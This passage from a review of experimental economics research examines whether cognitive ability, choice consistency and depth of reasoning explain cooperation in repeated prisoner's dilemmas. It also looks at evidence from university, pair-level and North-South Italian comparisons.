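The consistency index measures how far a person's choices depart from any sensible set of preferences. It counts choices like the one above and contradictions between rounds, such as preferring one division to another and later reversing that preference. The index is the largest fraction of the budgets at which these contradictions disappear, so a score of 1 means there were none. In the example, the person could have got the same two amounts the other way round, 40 in X and 80 in Y, for 80 per cent of the budget. That choice alone would limit their score to 0.8, as if they had wasted a fifth of their money. The median in Nottingham was 0.91.

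The experimenters split each session into quarters by this score, and participants then played 30 supergames at δ = 0.75 with others from their own quarter. The most consistent quarter cooperated about 21 percentage points more than the other three and earned about 5 points more per round. By the later supergames, its cooperation rate was close to 80 per cent, against about 50 per cent for the rest. The groups did not differ in the first round of the session, so the gap again appeared as people gained experience.

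Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues estimated errors by the same method as in Heidelberg.

| Players in Nottingham | Action errors, first half → second half | Transition errors, first half → second half | Always Defect, first half → second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most consistent quarter | 8.5% → 2.4% | 2.6% → 1.8% | 22% → 15% |
| Other three quarters | 12.5% → 8.4% | 3.9% → 3.7% | 39% → 40% |

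They conclude that more consistent people make fewer action errors because they carry out the action their strategy prescribes, while people with higher cognitive ability make fewer transition errors because they keep track of where they are in the strategy.

The Nottingham data support the link between consistency and action errors. In a stricter analysis that allows for players in the same group influencing one another, the most consistent quarter had an action error rate 5.4 percentage points lower in the first half, and the difference in transition errors was not statistically significant. But consistent people also tended to score slightly higher on the Raven test, and the main comparison of cooperation rates does not control for this, so some of the 21-point gap may be due to ability.

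The link between ability and transition errors is less certain. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues measured Raven scores in Nottingham but do not report whether these predicted either kind of error there. They rely on the Heidelberg results, where people with higher ability made fewer errors of both kinds. According to those estimates, 15 extra IQ points reduced action errors by about 1.7 percentage points and transition errors by about 0.8. Relative to how common each kind of error was, the two reductions are almost the same, though the estimate for transition errors is more precise.

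It is also hard to tell the two kinds of error apart. When a Tit-for-Tat player defects after the partner has cooperated, the choice looks the same whether the player lost track of the state or pressed the wrong button. For this strategy, the two can be separated only in the first round of a supergame, when there is no state to update. With Grim Trigger, a transition error leads to a run of defections and an action error to just one, but in Heidelberg the method could rarely distinguish Grim Trigger from Tit-for-Tat. The hypothesis that ability and consistency reduce different errors is reasonable, and a regression with both measures and both kinds of error could test it.

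### The effort of following a rule

People may also avoid a complicated strategy because they dislike the effort of following it, or expect to get it wrong. In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea paid people to carry out a series of rules and then asked how much they would pay to avoid doing so again. Many would pay substantial amounts. The amount depended on the structure of the rule, how Oprea presented it, and how much practice people had had with it.

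In an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting every time is often the simplest way to save effort. Matthew Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, made cooperative strategies harder to follow by having one of the two actions depend on the state of the game. Players then used cooperative strategies less and a simpler selfish strategy more, which means that a group can become less cooperative even if its members are as kind as before. Because Jones changed the difficulty of the strategies, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of high and low scorers.

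Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues describe a study by Guan and Oprea (2026), *Three faces of complexity in strategic choice*, that measures the effort of carrying out a strategy. People gave up as much as 44 per cent of their potential earnings to avoid strategies that were demanding to carry out round by round. This aversion was much the same at different levels of cognitive ability. If this is right, a stronger dislike of effort can't explain why low scorers cooperate less, though they might still carry out a complex strategy less well once they have chosen it.

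Computer simulations provide similar evidence. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016), strategies that took account of both players' last moves generally led to more cooperation than strategies that responded only to the partner's last move. Randomness in the strategies sometimes reduced cooperation. This randomness was part of the strategies rather than a mistake in carrying them out, but partners have to cope with unpredictable behaviour in either case.

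### Whether players meant to defect

In all these estimates, a choice counts as an error if it departs from the strategy that best fits the player's choices. But the player may have made that choice deliberately, as with the defections after mutual cooperation at Warwick.

Players do change their plans on purpose. *The Evolution of Cooperation*, an experiment on the monetary cost of switching strategies, found that people switched within a supergame even when they had to pay, but learned to play more cooperatively only when switching was free. Some apparent errors may therefore be deliberate trials that help people learn. If so, error rates fall over a session partly because players find a strategy they like and stop trying others.

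Constant defectors present a similar problem. If a player who usually defects cooperates once to see how the partner responds, the method will probably record an action error, even though a defector needs this kind of test to discover that cooperation pays. The low-score sessions in Heidelberg had many more constant defectors, so their higher rate of action errors may include more of these tests. If so, the calculation above overstates how often low scorers broke off cooperation by accident.

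The mixed sessions are another reason for doubt. In them, low scorers made action errors in 4.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 7.1 per cent when they played only with each other. Mixing removed about two-thirds of the gap between them and high scorers who played separately. An hour with abler partners is unlikely to have improved their basic ability to pay attention. Proto and colleagues suggest that low scorers concentrated harder because high scorers punished defection more reliably. They may also have experimented less because their partners were easier to predict. Under either explanation, a player's error rate depends partly on their partners.

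Some evidence suggests that people regard many of their own inconsistencies as mistakes. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which people said which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow and then often broke them. When they reconsidered these cases, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47 per cent of the time and gave up the rule 13 per cent of the time, leaving 40 per cent of the cases unresolved. The experiment did not involve repeated games, where a player may have reasons to defect that are unrelated to breaking a rule.

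Even deliberate defection usually loses points in these games. Against a Grim Trigger partner, a player who breaks off mutual cooperation loses an average of 67 points, as in the earlier comparison with Always Defect. Against Tit-for-Tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points but has a 75 per cent chance of losing 36 in the next round, and so loses 25 on average. A selfish player who defected on purpose would therefore have misjudged the partner or the value of future rounds, unless they had good reason to think the partner would defect anyway or would never punish.

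The objection therefore weakens the claim that low scorers make more mistakes in carrying out a strategy, but it doesn't suggest that they are shrewder or more selfish. It implies that some of the difference comes from choosing a strategy rather than carrying it out. Players might also differ in their goals, with some defecting on purpose to finish ahead of their partners. But players with that goal should defect from the start, and high and low scorers began by cooperating at similar rates.

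An experimenter can separate mistakes in carrying out a strategy from the choice of strategy by having players choose a complete strategy and letting the computer carry it out, so that nobody can press the wrong button or lose track of the state. Any remaining difference between high and low scorers must then come from the strategies they choose.

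## Whether reasoning about the partner explains the difference

Even when a computer carries out a player's strategy perfectly, the player still has to choose the strategy, and the best choice depends on what the partner is likely to do. People with higher cognitive ability may be better at predicting which strategies others will use, or at working out which strategy earns the most in response. Either skill could make them cooperate more when cooperation earns more, even if they are no kinder than others and no better at following a plan.

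People's strategies seem to follow from what they expect their partner to do. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players in each round what they expected the partner to do, and used the answers to infer which strategies the players thought others were using. Players with different strategies had different expectations, and most used a strategy that made sense given what they expected. So if ability changes expectations, it could also change cooperation.

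### Levels of reasoning

Economists often use the level-k model to describe how far people reason about each other, where k is the number of steps of reasoning. Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player assumes everyone else picks at random, expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22.

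In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the level-k model predicts the same choice for every player above level 0, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. Gill and Rosokha therefore apply the model to strategies for the whole repeated game. A level-0 player picks each available strategy with equal probability, a level-1 player chooses the best strategy against a level-0 partner, and a level-2 player chooses the best strategy against a level-1 partner. There may be no real level-0 players, since the model only requires that level-1 players imagine them.

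Suppose the only strategies are Always Defect, Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat. A level-1 player then expects two partners in three to cooperate conditionally. With the payoffs used at Warwick and δ = 0.75, conditional cooperation earns more than defection if more than about 16 per cent of partners cooperate conditionally, so the level-1 player does too. The level-2 player expects this and also cooperates. If mutual cooperation earns 32 points instead of 48, the required share rises to 81 per cent, so the level-1 player defects, and so does the level-2 player. Players with the same goals and the same depth of reasoning should thus cooperate in one game and defect in the other.

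### Choosing a plan for the computer to carry out

Gill and Rosokha tested the model on 394 students at Purdue University, who each played 25 supergames with changing partners at δ = 0.75. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session, and the other payoffs were the same as at Warwick. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in all three versions.

At the start of each supergame, students chose one of ten strategies, which the computer then played round by round on their screens. Economists call this strategy elicitation. The menu included Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Grim Trigger, Tit-for-Tat and three variants that punish differently. Lenient Grim punishes permanently after two defections in a row, Tit-for-Two-Tats also waits for two in a row but forgives, and Two-Tits-for-One-Tat punishes every defection for two rounds. Two other strategies defect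 in the first round and then follow Tit-for-Tat or Grim Trigger, and the last chooses at random in every round.

In the first and last supergames, students also estimated how many times out of 100 a partner would choose each strategy. They started with 400 points for this task and lost more the further their estimates were from the partner's actual choice. A student who gave every strategy a 10 per cent chance was certain to keep 220 points. One who put 100 per cent on a single strategy kept all 400 if the partner chose it and none otherwise.

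These estimates matter because people can choose the same strategy for different reasons. For example, two students in the 32-point sessions chose Always Defect. One was certain that the partner would choose it too, which fits level 2. The other thought the partner equally likely to choose Always Defect or Two-Tits-for-One-Tat, which fits neither level.

### Ability and depth of reasoning

Gill and Rosokha counted a student as level 1 or level 2 if the student's strategy and estimates were both close enough to those predicted for that level. They allowed a loss of about 11 or 12 per cent of the possible payoff, because this tolerance placed the most students in exactly one level. The last column of the table is calculated by subtraction.

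| Supergame | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Fits both | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.7% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| Last | 7.6% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

Among students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 (p = 0.002). When Gill and Rosokha varied the tolerance within a plausible range, the estimate ranged from about 7 to 14 points. Practice made a larger difference, raising the probability of being at level 2 by 22 points from the first supergame to the last. A questionnaire measure of kindness had no clear relation to level.

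A higher level of reasoning is not always an advantage, because the level-2 strategy is best against level-1 partners and a participant's actual partners may not be level-1. By the last supergame, participants with higher cognitive ability did estimate others' strategies slightly more accurately, though Gill and Rosokha describe the relationship as modest.

### Whether deeper reasoning favours cooperation

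To compare what the two levels chose, Gill and Rosokha assigned each student who fitted both levels to the one that matched the student's estimates more closely. The next table gives the combined share of strategies that cooperate in the first round, summed from the published shares, and the share of Always Defect. Arrows show the change from the first supergame to the last.

| Points each for mutual cooperation | Level 1: opens with cooperation | Level 2: opens with cooperation | Level 1: Always Defect | Level 2: Always Defect |
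|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23% → 22% | 0% → 9% | 27% → 23% | 84% → 61% |
| 40 | 68% → 83% | 46% → 50% | 26% → 11% | 45% → 38% |
| 48 | 97% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Level-2 students defected more than level-1 students when cooperation earned little, but nearly everyone at both levels opened with cooperation when it earned a lot. The classification partly guarantees these results, because students count as level 2 only if their choices roughly fit level-2 expectations. Still, the table shows that deeper reasoning does not favour cooperation in general.

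The level-2 students were divided in the 40-point game, probably because level-1 play is hard to predict there. Against a partner who picks among the ten strategies at random, Always Defect earns an average of about 131 points per supergame in all three versions, while Lenient Grim earns about 117 in the 32-point game, 142 in the 40-point game and 167 in the 48-point game. At 40 points the two averages are fairly close, so a level-2 student could reasonably expect a level-1 partner to choose either strategy.

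In the 48-point game, 36 per cent of level-2 students chose Always Cooperate in the first supergame, compared with 15 per cent of level-1 students. The level-2 students expected only about 14 per cent of partners to choose a strategy that opens with defection. Against the partners they expected, giving up the threat of punishment loses only a few points, so their choice need not reflect generosity.

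The students at Warwick and Heidelberg played the 48-point game. Both levels cooperate in this game, so a difference between level 1 and level 2 can't explain why so many low scorers there always defected. At Purdue, only students who fitted neither level chose Always Defect in this game, and 39 per cent of them did so in the first supergame. Pessimism about their partners does not fully explain their choices as a group. Given their average expectations, Lenient Grim would have earned about 150 points and Always Defect about 122, though some of them may have been sure of meeting a defector.

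Students with lower ability were also only slightly more likely to be in this group. Across all three versions, the published estimates imply that a student who scored one standard deviation higher was about 1 percentage point less likely to fit neither level. Ability mainly separated level 2 students from level 1 students, and that distinction makes almost no difference to cooperation in the Warwick game.

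### Ability without a gap in cooperation

Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already analysed the same choices. Students' expectations strongly predicted whether they cooperated, but their reasoning scores did not.

The small effect of ability on depth of reasoning makes this less surprising. An increase of one standard deviation in ability moved about 5 per cent of students into level 2, mostly from level 1. In the 32- and 40-point games, level-2 students were 13 to 33 percentage points less likely to open with cooperation, so this shift would lower cooperation by one or two points. It would have almost no effect in the 48-point game. By comparison, the gap in cooperation between high- and low-score sessions in Heidelberg was about 30 points.

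Other traits may matter more for what people expect. In the working-paper version of the same study, Gill and Rosokha (2022) found that students who described themselves as trusting ended up more optimistic about others and cooperated more. Trusting students responded more strongly when a partner cooperated, while less trusting students responded more strongly when a partner defected. Trust was almost uncorrelated with reasoning scores.

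Pattern tests may also miss part of a person's ability to understand a partner. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) had over 600 people play a game with a known number of rounds. Pairs could invest in a joint task that paid only if both took part. The study measured theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think and feel, by asking participants to read emotions from photographs of eyes. Overall, 43 per cent of pairs reached the best joint outcome, and a pair whose average theory-of-mind score was one standard deviation higher was about 5 percentage points more likely to do so. Scores on matrix reasoning, a pattern test, had only weak effects. The game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, but the result suggests that people can be good at predicting others without being especially good at abstract puzzles.

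### What the missing gap suggests about errors

At Purdue, where the computer carried out the strategies, ability made no detectable difference to cooperation. One would expect this if the gap at Warwick and Heidelberg came from mistakes in carrying out a strategy. If those mistakes also led low scorers to give up on cooperation, the computer would have removed that reason for giving up too.

However, the Purdue experiment had no group that played by hand, so the comparison is not a clean test. The experiment also differed from the earlier ones in ways that could have removed the gap. Before the first paid supergame, students played ten practice supergames against themselves, spent three minutes reading about the strategies and then had five minutes to test them against one another, trying 16 pairs on average. A low scorer at Warwick might have needed most of a session to learn as much about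 the value of lasting cooperation.

The menu also helped students, because they only had to recognise a good strategy, while players at Warwick had to think of one. Purdue students also played with partners of all abilities, which had narrowed the gap in the earlier experiments. Only a third of the sessions used the 48-point payoffs, so there could be a positive effect in that game despite a null result for the whole sample.

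Strategy elicitation prevents deliberate deviations as well as mistakes. A student who has chosen Tit-for-Tat can't abandon it in round four to take two extra points. A binding plan would therefore close the gap whether low scorers at Warwick gave in to that temptation knowingly or pressed the wrong button. The Purdue result fits both the goal-neglect explanation and simple carelessness.

Choosing strategies in advance does not seem to change average behaviour much. Gill and Rosokha cite two experiments in which the mix of strategies people chose in advance resembled the mix researchers had estimated from round-by-round play. Choosing in advance could still change the gap between high and low scorers without changing the average. To find out, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same training and payoffs, then randomly assign some people to play round by round and others to submit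 a strategy for the computer to play.

### When players can see each other's scores

In all these experiments, players knew nothing about a partner's ability. Lambrecht and colleagues tested what happens when players have some information about it. They recruited 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt, 100 of whom played the prisoner's dilemma with the Warwick payoffs and δ = 0.75. Everyone first answered 36 Raven items. In about half the sessions, players then saw a line from 0 to 36 with their own score marked on it, along with a narrow range containing their partner's score. The experimenters never described the test as a measure of intelligence.

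When players could see the scores, those with the higher score in a pair were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round of a supergame. Because most players cooperated in either case, this drop corresponds to a fall of almost 80 per cent in the odds of cooperating. Lower scorers also cooperated less, but this change was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Both effects were stronger when the scores were further apart. Across all players, first-round cooperation fell by about 12 percentage points.

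Lower scorers earned 2.3 fewer points in the first round of a supergame because they more often cooperated with a partner who defected. Higher scorers' first-round earnings did not change significantly.

Lambrecht and colleagues conclude that higher scorers trust lower-scoring partners less, but they did not ask players what they expected, so their data can't distinguish distrust from an attempt to exploit the partner. A higher scorer might defect to protect themselves, expecting the partner to misunderstand the game, or to profit, expecting the partner to cooperate whatever happens. Lambrecht and colleagues mention both possibilities.

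If the higher scorers distrusted their lower-scoring partners, they were largely mistaken. In the first half of the disclosure sessions, an estimated 17 per cent of lower scorers used Always Defect, and nearly all the others cooperated conditionally. Ignoring errors, a higher scorer who always defected against that mix would have earned about 50 points less per supergame than one who used Grim Trigger. In that case, the higher scorers had reasoned about their partners but reached a conclusion that could cost both players money.

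The estimated strategies do not closely match the first-round choices. Higher scorers used Always Defect about equally often with and without disclosure, at 14 and 13 per cent. Among lower scorers, its use fell from 25 to 17 per cent with disclosure, which suggests more trust in able partners, but their first-round choices weakly suggest the opposite. These estimates are imprecise, and there were only six prisoner's dilemma sessions. The evidence for the drop in first-round cooperation is stronger, though the analysis probably overstates its precision because it treats players in the same session as independent.

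### Demanding the better half

The other 330 participants played the Battle of the Sexes, in which every profitable outcome favours one player. One version used the Warwick payoffs of 48 and 25 points, and in the other the less favoured player got only 12.

In the 48–25 game, seeing the scores made higher scorers about 6 percentage points more likely to insist on the outcome they preferred. The same people insisted more often with a lower-scoring partner than with a higher-scoring one, so a fixed trait such as stubbornness can't explain the difference. Higher scorers still reached their preferred outcome no more often than without disclosure, while lower scorers reached theirs about 6 points less often, and pairs failed to coordinate more often.

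In the 48–12 game, higher scorers did not insist more when they could see the scores. Lower scorers got their preferred outcome about 5 percentage points more often, and overall coordination did not change significantly. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that lower scorers were less willing to settle for 12 points than for 25, and that higher scorers anticipated this and held back. A concern for fairness could also have restrained higher scorers, but it should have restrained them at least somewhat in the 48–25 game too.

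These results suggest that cooperativeness does not rise steadily with ability. The same kind of player cooperated less, pushed harder or gave way depending on the game and on what they knew about their partner.

### Petrol stations that keep prices high

Competing petrol stations face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each can win customers by cutting its price, but if its rivals do the same, all the stations earn less. A manager who expects rivals to match a price cut has a reason not to make one.

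Gill and Rosokha report that *Minds, models and markets* (Han, Huffman and Liu, 2026) found that managers with high cognitive skill set higher prices. Han and colleagues measured the managers' levels of reasoning with a separate one-shot game and asked them survey questions about pricing. In their interpretation, level-2 managers, unlike level-1 managers, anticipate how rivals will respond to a price cut.

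This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A manager's level of reasoning in a short game may not carry over to daily pricing, and the survey did not reward accurate answers. Skilled managers may also charge more for other reasons. For instance, companies may put them in charge of stations in better locations.

If the explanation is right, the managers are doing what the high scorers at Warwick did, giving up a quick gain to protect a profitable relationship. But the experimenter paid for the extra points from mutual cooperation in the laboratory, whereas drivers pay for the stations' extra profit. If two stations that together sell 10,000 litres a day keep their price 4 cents higher by not undercutting each other, their customers pay €400 more every day. Counting only how often the two stations "cooperated" would give them a high score without accounting for the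 harm to their customers.

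## Whether the pattern holds across universities, pairs and regions

Most of the experiments so far compared individuals or laboratory groups. Other researchers have compared pairs of players, whole universities and regions of a country. Cooperation takes two people, so ability may matter more for pairs and populations than for individuals. At Warwick and Heidelberg, low scorers cooperated more when they had able partners, so how they played did not depend only on their own scores. But universities and regions also differ in wealth, customs and much else, which makes any effect of ability harder to isolate.

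### What group averages can hide

Inferring how individuals behave from differences between groups can be a mistake, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Suppose two universities have 100 students each, and every student plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with others from the same university. The table shows how often they cooperate.

| | University A | University B | Both together |
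|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 40% (80 students) | 70% (20 students) | 46% |
| High scorers | 30% (20 students) | 60% (80 students) | 54% |
| All students | 38% | 62% | 50% |

University B has more high scorers and a higher cooperation rate, but within each university, high scorers cooperate 10 percentage points less than low scorers. Something else about University B must raise everyone's cooperation. Perhaps it is small and its students expect to meet again. When all 200 students are pooled, high scorers still seem to cooperate more, but only because most of them attend University B.

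Able groups may cooperate more than others even if a person's own score doesn't predict that person's choices. If players respond strongly to their partners, ability may mainly predict what a pair achieves together.

### Universities with higher test scores

In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008), Garett Jones combined 36 studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. He compared the cooperation rate in each study with the university's average SAT score, so he didn't need the players' own scores. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average.

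Jones reports that this result held in a variety of robustness tests. Such tests can show that a result doesn't depend on one unusual study or one way of analysing the data, but they can't adjust for unmeasured differences between universities, several of which could produce the same pattern.

Besides test scores, selective universities consider school grades and references, which also reward self-control and getting on with others, so they may admit people who would cooperate more at any level of ability. Their students also tend to come from richer families and may be less tempted by a few extra cents for defecting. They may also see the other players as part of their community, or expect to run into them later.

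The experiments also spanned more than four decades and differed in their payoffs, number of rounds and instructions. If researchers at high-scoring universities more often chose designs that reward cooperation, their students would have cooperated more for that reason. With 36 studies, an analysis can control for only a few of these differences at once.

### Two players and their combined score

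Comparing pairs within one experiment avoids most of these problems, because every pair plays the same game under the same conditions. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014), in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, describe two earlier experiments of this kind. In 1974, Terhune had pairs play 150 rounds and found a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.1 between their average score on the Wonderlic, a short reasoning test, and how often both cooperated.

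In 1999, Segal and Hershberger reported a clearer result for twins who knowingly played 100 rounds against each other. A pair's average IQ correlated at 0.31 with mutual cooperation and at −0.27 with mutual defection. However, twins usually have similar scores, so this experiment can hardly separate the effect of a player's own ability from that of the partner's. Twins also have a relationship that continues after the game, and they share an upbringing. A family that encourages both learning and fairness could produce the same correlations.

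Al-Ubaydli and colleagues paired students anonymously at George Mason University in Virginia. Each pair knew the game would last ten rounds. Each player earned $1 a round if both cooperated and 25 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $1.50 and the cooperator earned nothing. The students took a 60-item Raven test after playing, so the test couldn't influence how they played.

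The analysis covers 167 students and 83 pairs. A student's own score did not significantly predict how often that student cooperated. But if both players scored one standard deviation higher, the estimated share of rounds in which both cooperated rose by about 10 percentage points, from 22 to 32 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this increase is about 1 to 19 points. The evidence that higher-scoring pairs earned more money was weak.

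Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that the link between ability and cooperation may be emergent, appearing in pairs of able players but not in individuals. But a small individual effect could produce both results. Both players cooperated in 22 per cent of rounds and the overall cooperation rate was 40 per cent, so only one player cooperated in 36 per cent. The estimated effect of a student's own score was 2.6 percentage points per standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

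If the partner's score matters as much as the player's own, raising both scores would raise each player's cooperation rate by 5.2 points. If this increase came entirely from rounds in which one player had been cooperating alone, mutual cooperation would rise by twice as much, 10.4 points, because only one player has to change in each of those rounds. This is almost exactly the estimate for pairs.

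*Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* contrasts the George Mason findings with those of Jones. But Jones compared university averages, so a weak effect of a person's own score doesn't contradict him. The sizes of the effects are harder to reconcile. Individual SAT scores have a standard deviation of roughly 200 points, so Jones's figures, if they are percentage points, amount to 10 to 16 points of cooperation per standard deviation, well above the individual estimate of 2.6. At a high-scoring university, a student's partners also tend to score high, which could account for part of the difference, and the rival explanations above could account for the rest. The individual estimate is too imprecise to determine how large each part is.

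### How able pairs keep cooperation going

At George Mason, test scores had no relation to cooperation in the first round, but they did in the second among students whose pair had just cooperated. In the main analysis, a student who scored one standard deviation higher was over 25 percentage points more likely to cooperate again, but this estimate rests on only about 25 students. A simpler model with more controls used all 51 students whose pair had cooperated and estimated a difference of 11 points, significant only at the 10 per cent level. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, but its timing matches the results from Warwick, where high and low scorers also cooperated at similar rates at first.

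At George Mason, the higher of a pair's two scores predicted mutual cooperation about as well as the average did, and the lower score predicted it somewhat less well. The lower score should predict best if one careless player is enough to ruin cooperation. The results fit better with the idea that an able player can keep a less able partner cooperating, but the estimates are too close together to show which explanation is right.

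The same students also played ten rounds of a Stag Hunt, in which neither player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2011), in *Patience and coordination in the repeated stag hunt*, found that cognitive ability was unrelated to any aspect of behaviour in this game. Pairs with more patience on average both chose stag more often, but patience did not predict cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If high scorers were friendlier or more trusting, they should have done better in both games. Proto and colleagues found the same contrast between the two games at Warwick, using groups instead of pairs.

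*Coordination and Cooperation* reports that people who choose stag in the Stag Hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games, perhaps because uncertainty about their partner deters them less. Willingness to rely on a stranger may therefore affect cooperation independently of reasoning ability.

None of these comparisons shows that reasoning capacity causes cooperation, since people with different scores differ in other ways too. Researchers can test whether it does by reducing players' available capacity. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Duffy and Smith had groups of four play a repeated prisoner's dilemma while remembering a number. In 12 of the 15 runs, all four players were given numbers of the same length, either two digits or seven.

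Players with the short number tended to cooperate more in early rounds, though this difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. They then moved to mutual defection faster in the last five rounds. People with more attention to spare for their own interests would play this way, whereas greater kindness would not explain the faster move to defection.

In an experiment by Milinski and Wedekind, some players had to play a memory game between rounds. They remembered earlier rounds less well and used a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift less. A player using this strategy repeats a choice that turned out well and changes one that turned out badly, which requires remembering both players' last choices. Players who used it cooperated more and earned more, so the result supports the view that limited memory can make cooperation harder.

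### A gap between northern and southern Italy

Italy has been a single country since 1861, but its South remains much poorer than its North, with output per person of €13,704 compared with €23,837 in 2009. In the 1950s, the American political scientist Edward Banfield studied a southern village and concluded that people there cared only about the immediate gain of their own families. Others blamed the South's poverty on poor roads, bad government or organised crime, which can make cooperation less rewarding even for people willing to cooperate.

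To separate these explanations, Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues (2016), in *Amoral Familism, Social Capital, or Trust?*, took a mobile laboratory to Cuneo and Faenza in the North and Crotone and Ragusa in the South. The 618 participants roughly matched the Italian population in age, sex and employment. The games and payoffs were identical everywhere, and participants knew that everyone in the room was local.

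About 370 of them played a public goods game for eight rounds, in groups of four that changed every round. Each player had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Northerners contributed 9.4 tokens on average and Southerners 8.2. The rest played a trust game, in which one player could keep a safe amount or rely on two others to return a favour. Northerners took the risk 48 per cent of the time and Southerners 36 per cent.

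The trust-game players also decided how to divide money in a dictator game. About 26 per cent of participants in both the North and the South were selfish or had only weak concern for others. When Bigoni and colleagues held these preferences constant, the gap in trust remained. This is good evidence against Banfield's explanation, at least for dealings with strangers from the same area.

The evidence for a gap between north and south is weaker because the experiment covered only two cities in each. Both northern cities had higher averages than both southern ones, but this would happen by chance one time in six if region made no difference.

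### What people expect of Southerners

In a later study, *At the Root of the North-South Cooperation Gap in Italy*, Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause of the gap among students at the University of Bologna who were born in the North or the South. In the first experiment, 134 students said how much they would contribute to a common pot for every possible average contribution by the others. Northern and southern students responded similarly, giving about half a token more for each extra token that others gave. Among the Northerners, 62 per cent were conditional cooperators and 17 per cent were free riders, who never contributed. Among the Southerners, the figures were 70 and 9 per cent. Neither difference suggests that Southerners are less willing to cooperate.

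In the second experiment, 290 students guessed how much people in Cuneo and Crotone had contributed in the earlier study, earning money for accurate guesses. They expected 10.0 tokens in Cuneo and 8.9 in Crotone, and students from both regions expected a difference of about this size. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that Southerners cooperate less with each other mainly because they expect less cooperation from each other.

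Pessimism probably explains part of the gap, but these figures are too small to explain all of it. If people in the four cities responded to their expectations as the students did, contributions would change by only half as much as expectations. A gap of 1.2 tokens in contributions would then require a gap of about 2.4 tokens in expectations, but the students reported a gap of only 1.1. People in the four cities could also see after each round what others had contributed, which should have corrected some mistaken expectations.

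The second explanation in the 2019 study is aversion to betrayal. Students chose between a safe payment and a risky one, stating how likely a good outcome had to be for them to take the risk. The outcome depended on another student's choice in one version and on a random draw in the other. Southerners required a probability of 62 per cent when a person decided and 49 per cent when chance did. For Northerners, the figures were 61 and 58 per cent.

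The difference between the two versions was significant only among Southerners, but the two regions did not differ significantly from each other. Participants from both regions required almost the same probability when they had to rely on a person. Southerners stood out only in being more willing to take a chance on the random draw, so the result is poor evidence that fear of betrayal makes them cooperate less.

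### When players don't know where the partner lives

Aassve, Conzo and Mattioli (2021), in *Was Banfield right?*, ran an online experiment with 1,015 people from all over Italy, who were not told where their partners lived. Each had €10 for a public goods game. People in the South contributed an estimated 13 cents less than other Italians, with a margin of error of about 45 cents. The earlier gap of 1.2 tokens out of 20 corresponds to about 60 cents here, so this experiment should have been able to detect it. There was no significant gap in trust or dictator giving either.

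Southerners returned less money in the trust game, especially when the partner had sent a lot. Aassve and colleagues describe this as a gap between South and North, but in their more detailed figures, people in the Centre and North-East also returned less than those in the North-West. The average difference from the North-West was €1.28 in the South, €1.15 in the Centre and €1.06 in the North-East. People in Sicily and Sardinia, which the analysis counts separately from the South, returned about as much as those in the North-West. Ragusa, the least cooperative city in the 2016 experiment, is in Sicily.

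Information about partners may explain why the studies disagree. In *In-group self-discrimination. A survey experiment on the Italian North-South divide*, Ballicu told some of 2,400 Italians that the other person came from their own region or from the opposite end of the country, and told the rest nothing about the person's region. Without this information, there was no regional difference. Southerners were less trusting when they knew the other person was also a Southerner.

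The Bologna students show a similar pattern. In groups drawn from all over Italy, when students chose contributions without knowing what the others would give, Southerners contributed 10.7 tokens and Northerners 10.1, not a significant difference. Reasoning ability doesn't change when a person learns where the partner lives, so lower ability among Southerners, even if it existed, couldn't by itself explain a gap that depends on this information. Ability could still affect how people react to the information, as it did in Heidelberg and Frankfurt when players saw each other's test scores.

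### Whether the Italian studies measured ability

In their 2016 comparisons, Bigoni and colleagues controlled for how well participants understood the task, but did not use a reasoning test. They measured understanding by speed and mistakes on practice questions, and identified the slowest and least accurate tenth separately in each city. About the same share of people therefore counted as having trouble everywhere, so the measure could not show whether people in one region understood the game better. It also did not predict how much people contributed.

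In the 2019 study, students answered three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test and two matrix puzzles, without payment for correct answers. Students from the two regions responded similarly to others' contributions whether or not these scores were held constant, so there was no regional gap in these responses for ability to explain. The published tables do not show whether the scores predicted anything or differed between regions, and five questions would distinguish poorly among university students. Aassve and colleagues controlled for education and personality, but not for reasoning scores.

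Falk and colleagues' survey of 76 countries can't fill this gap, because it included neither a reasoning test nor a repeated game.

### From laboratory groups to nations

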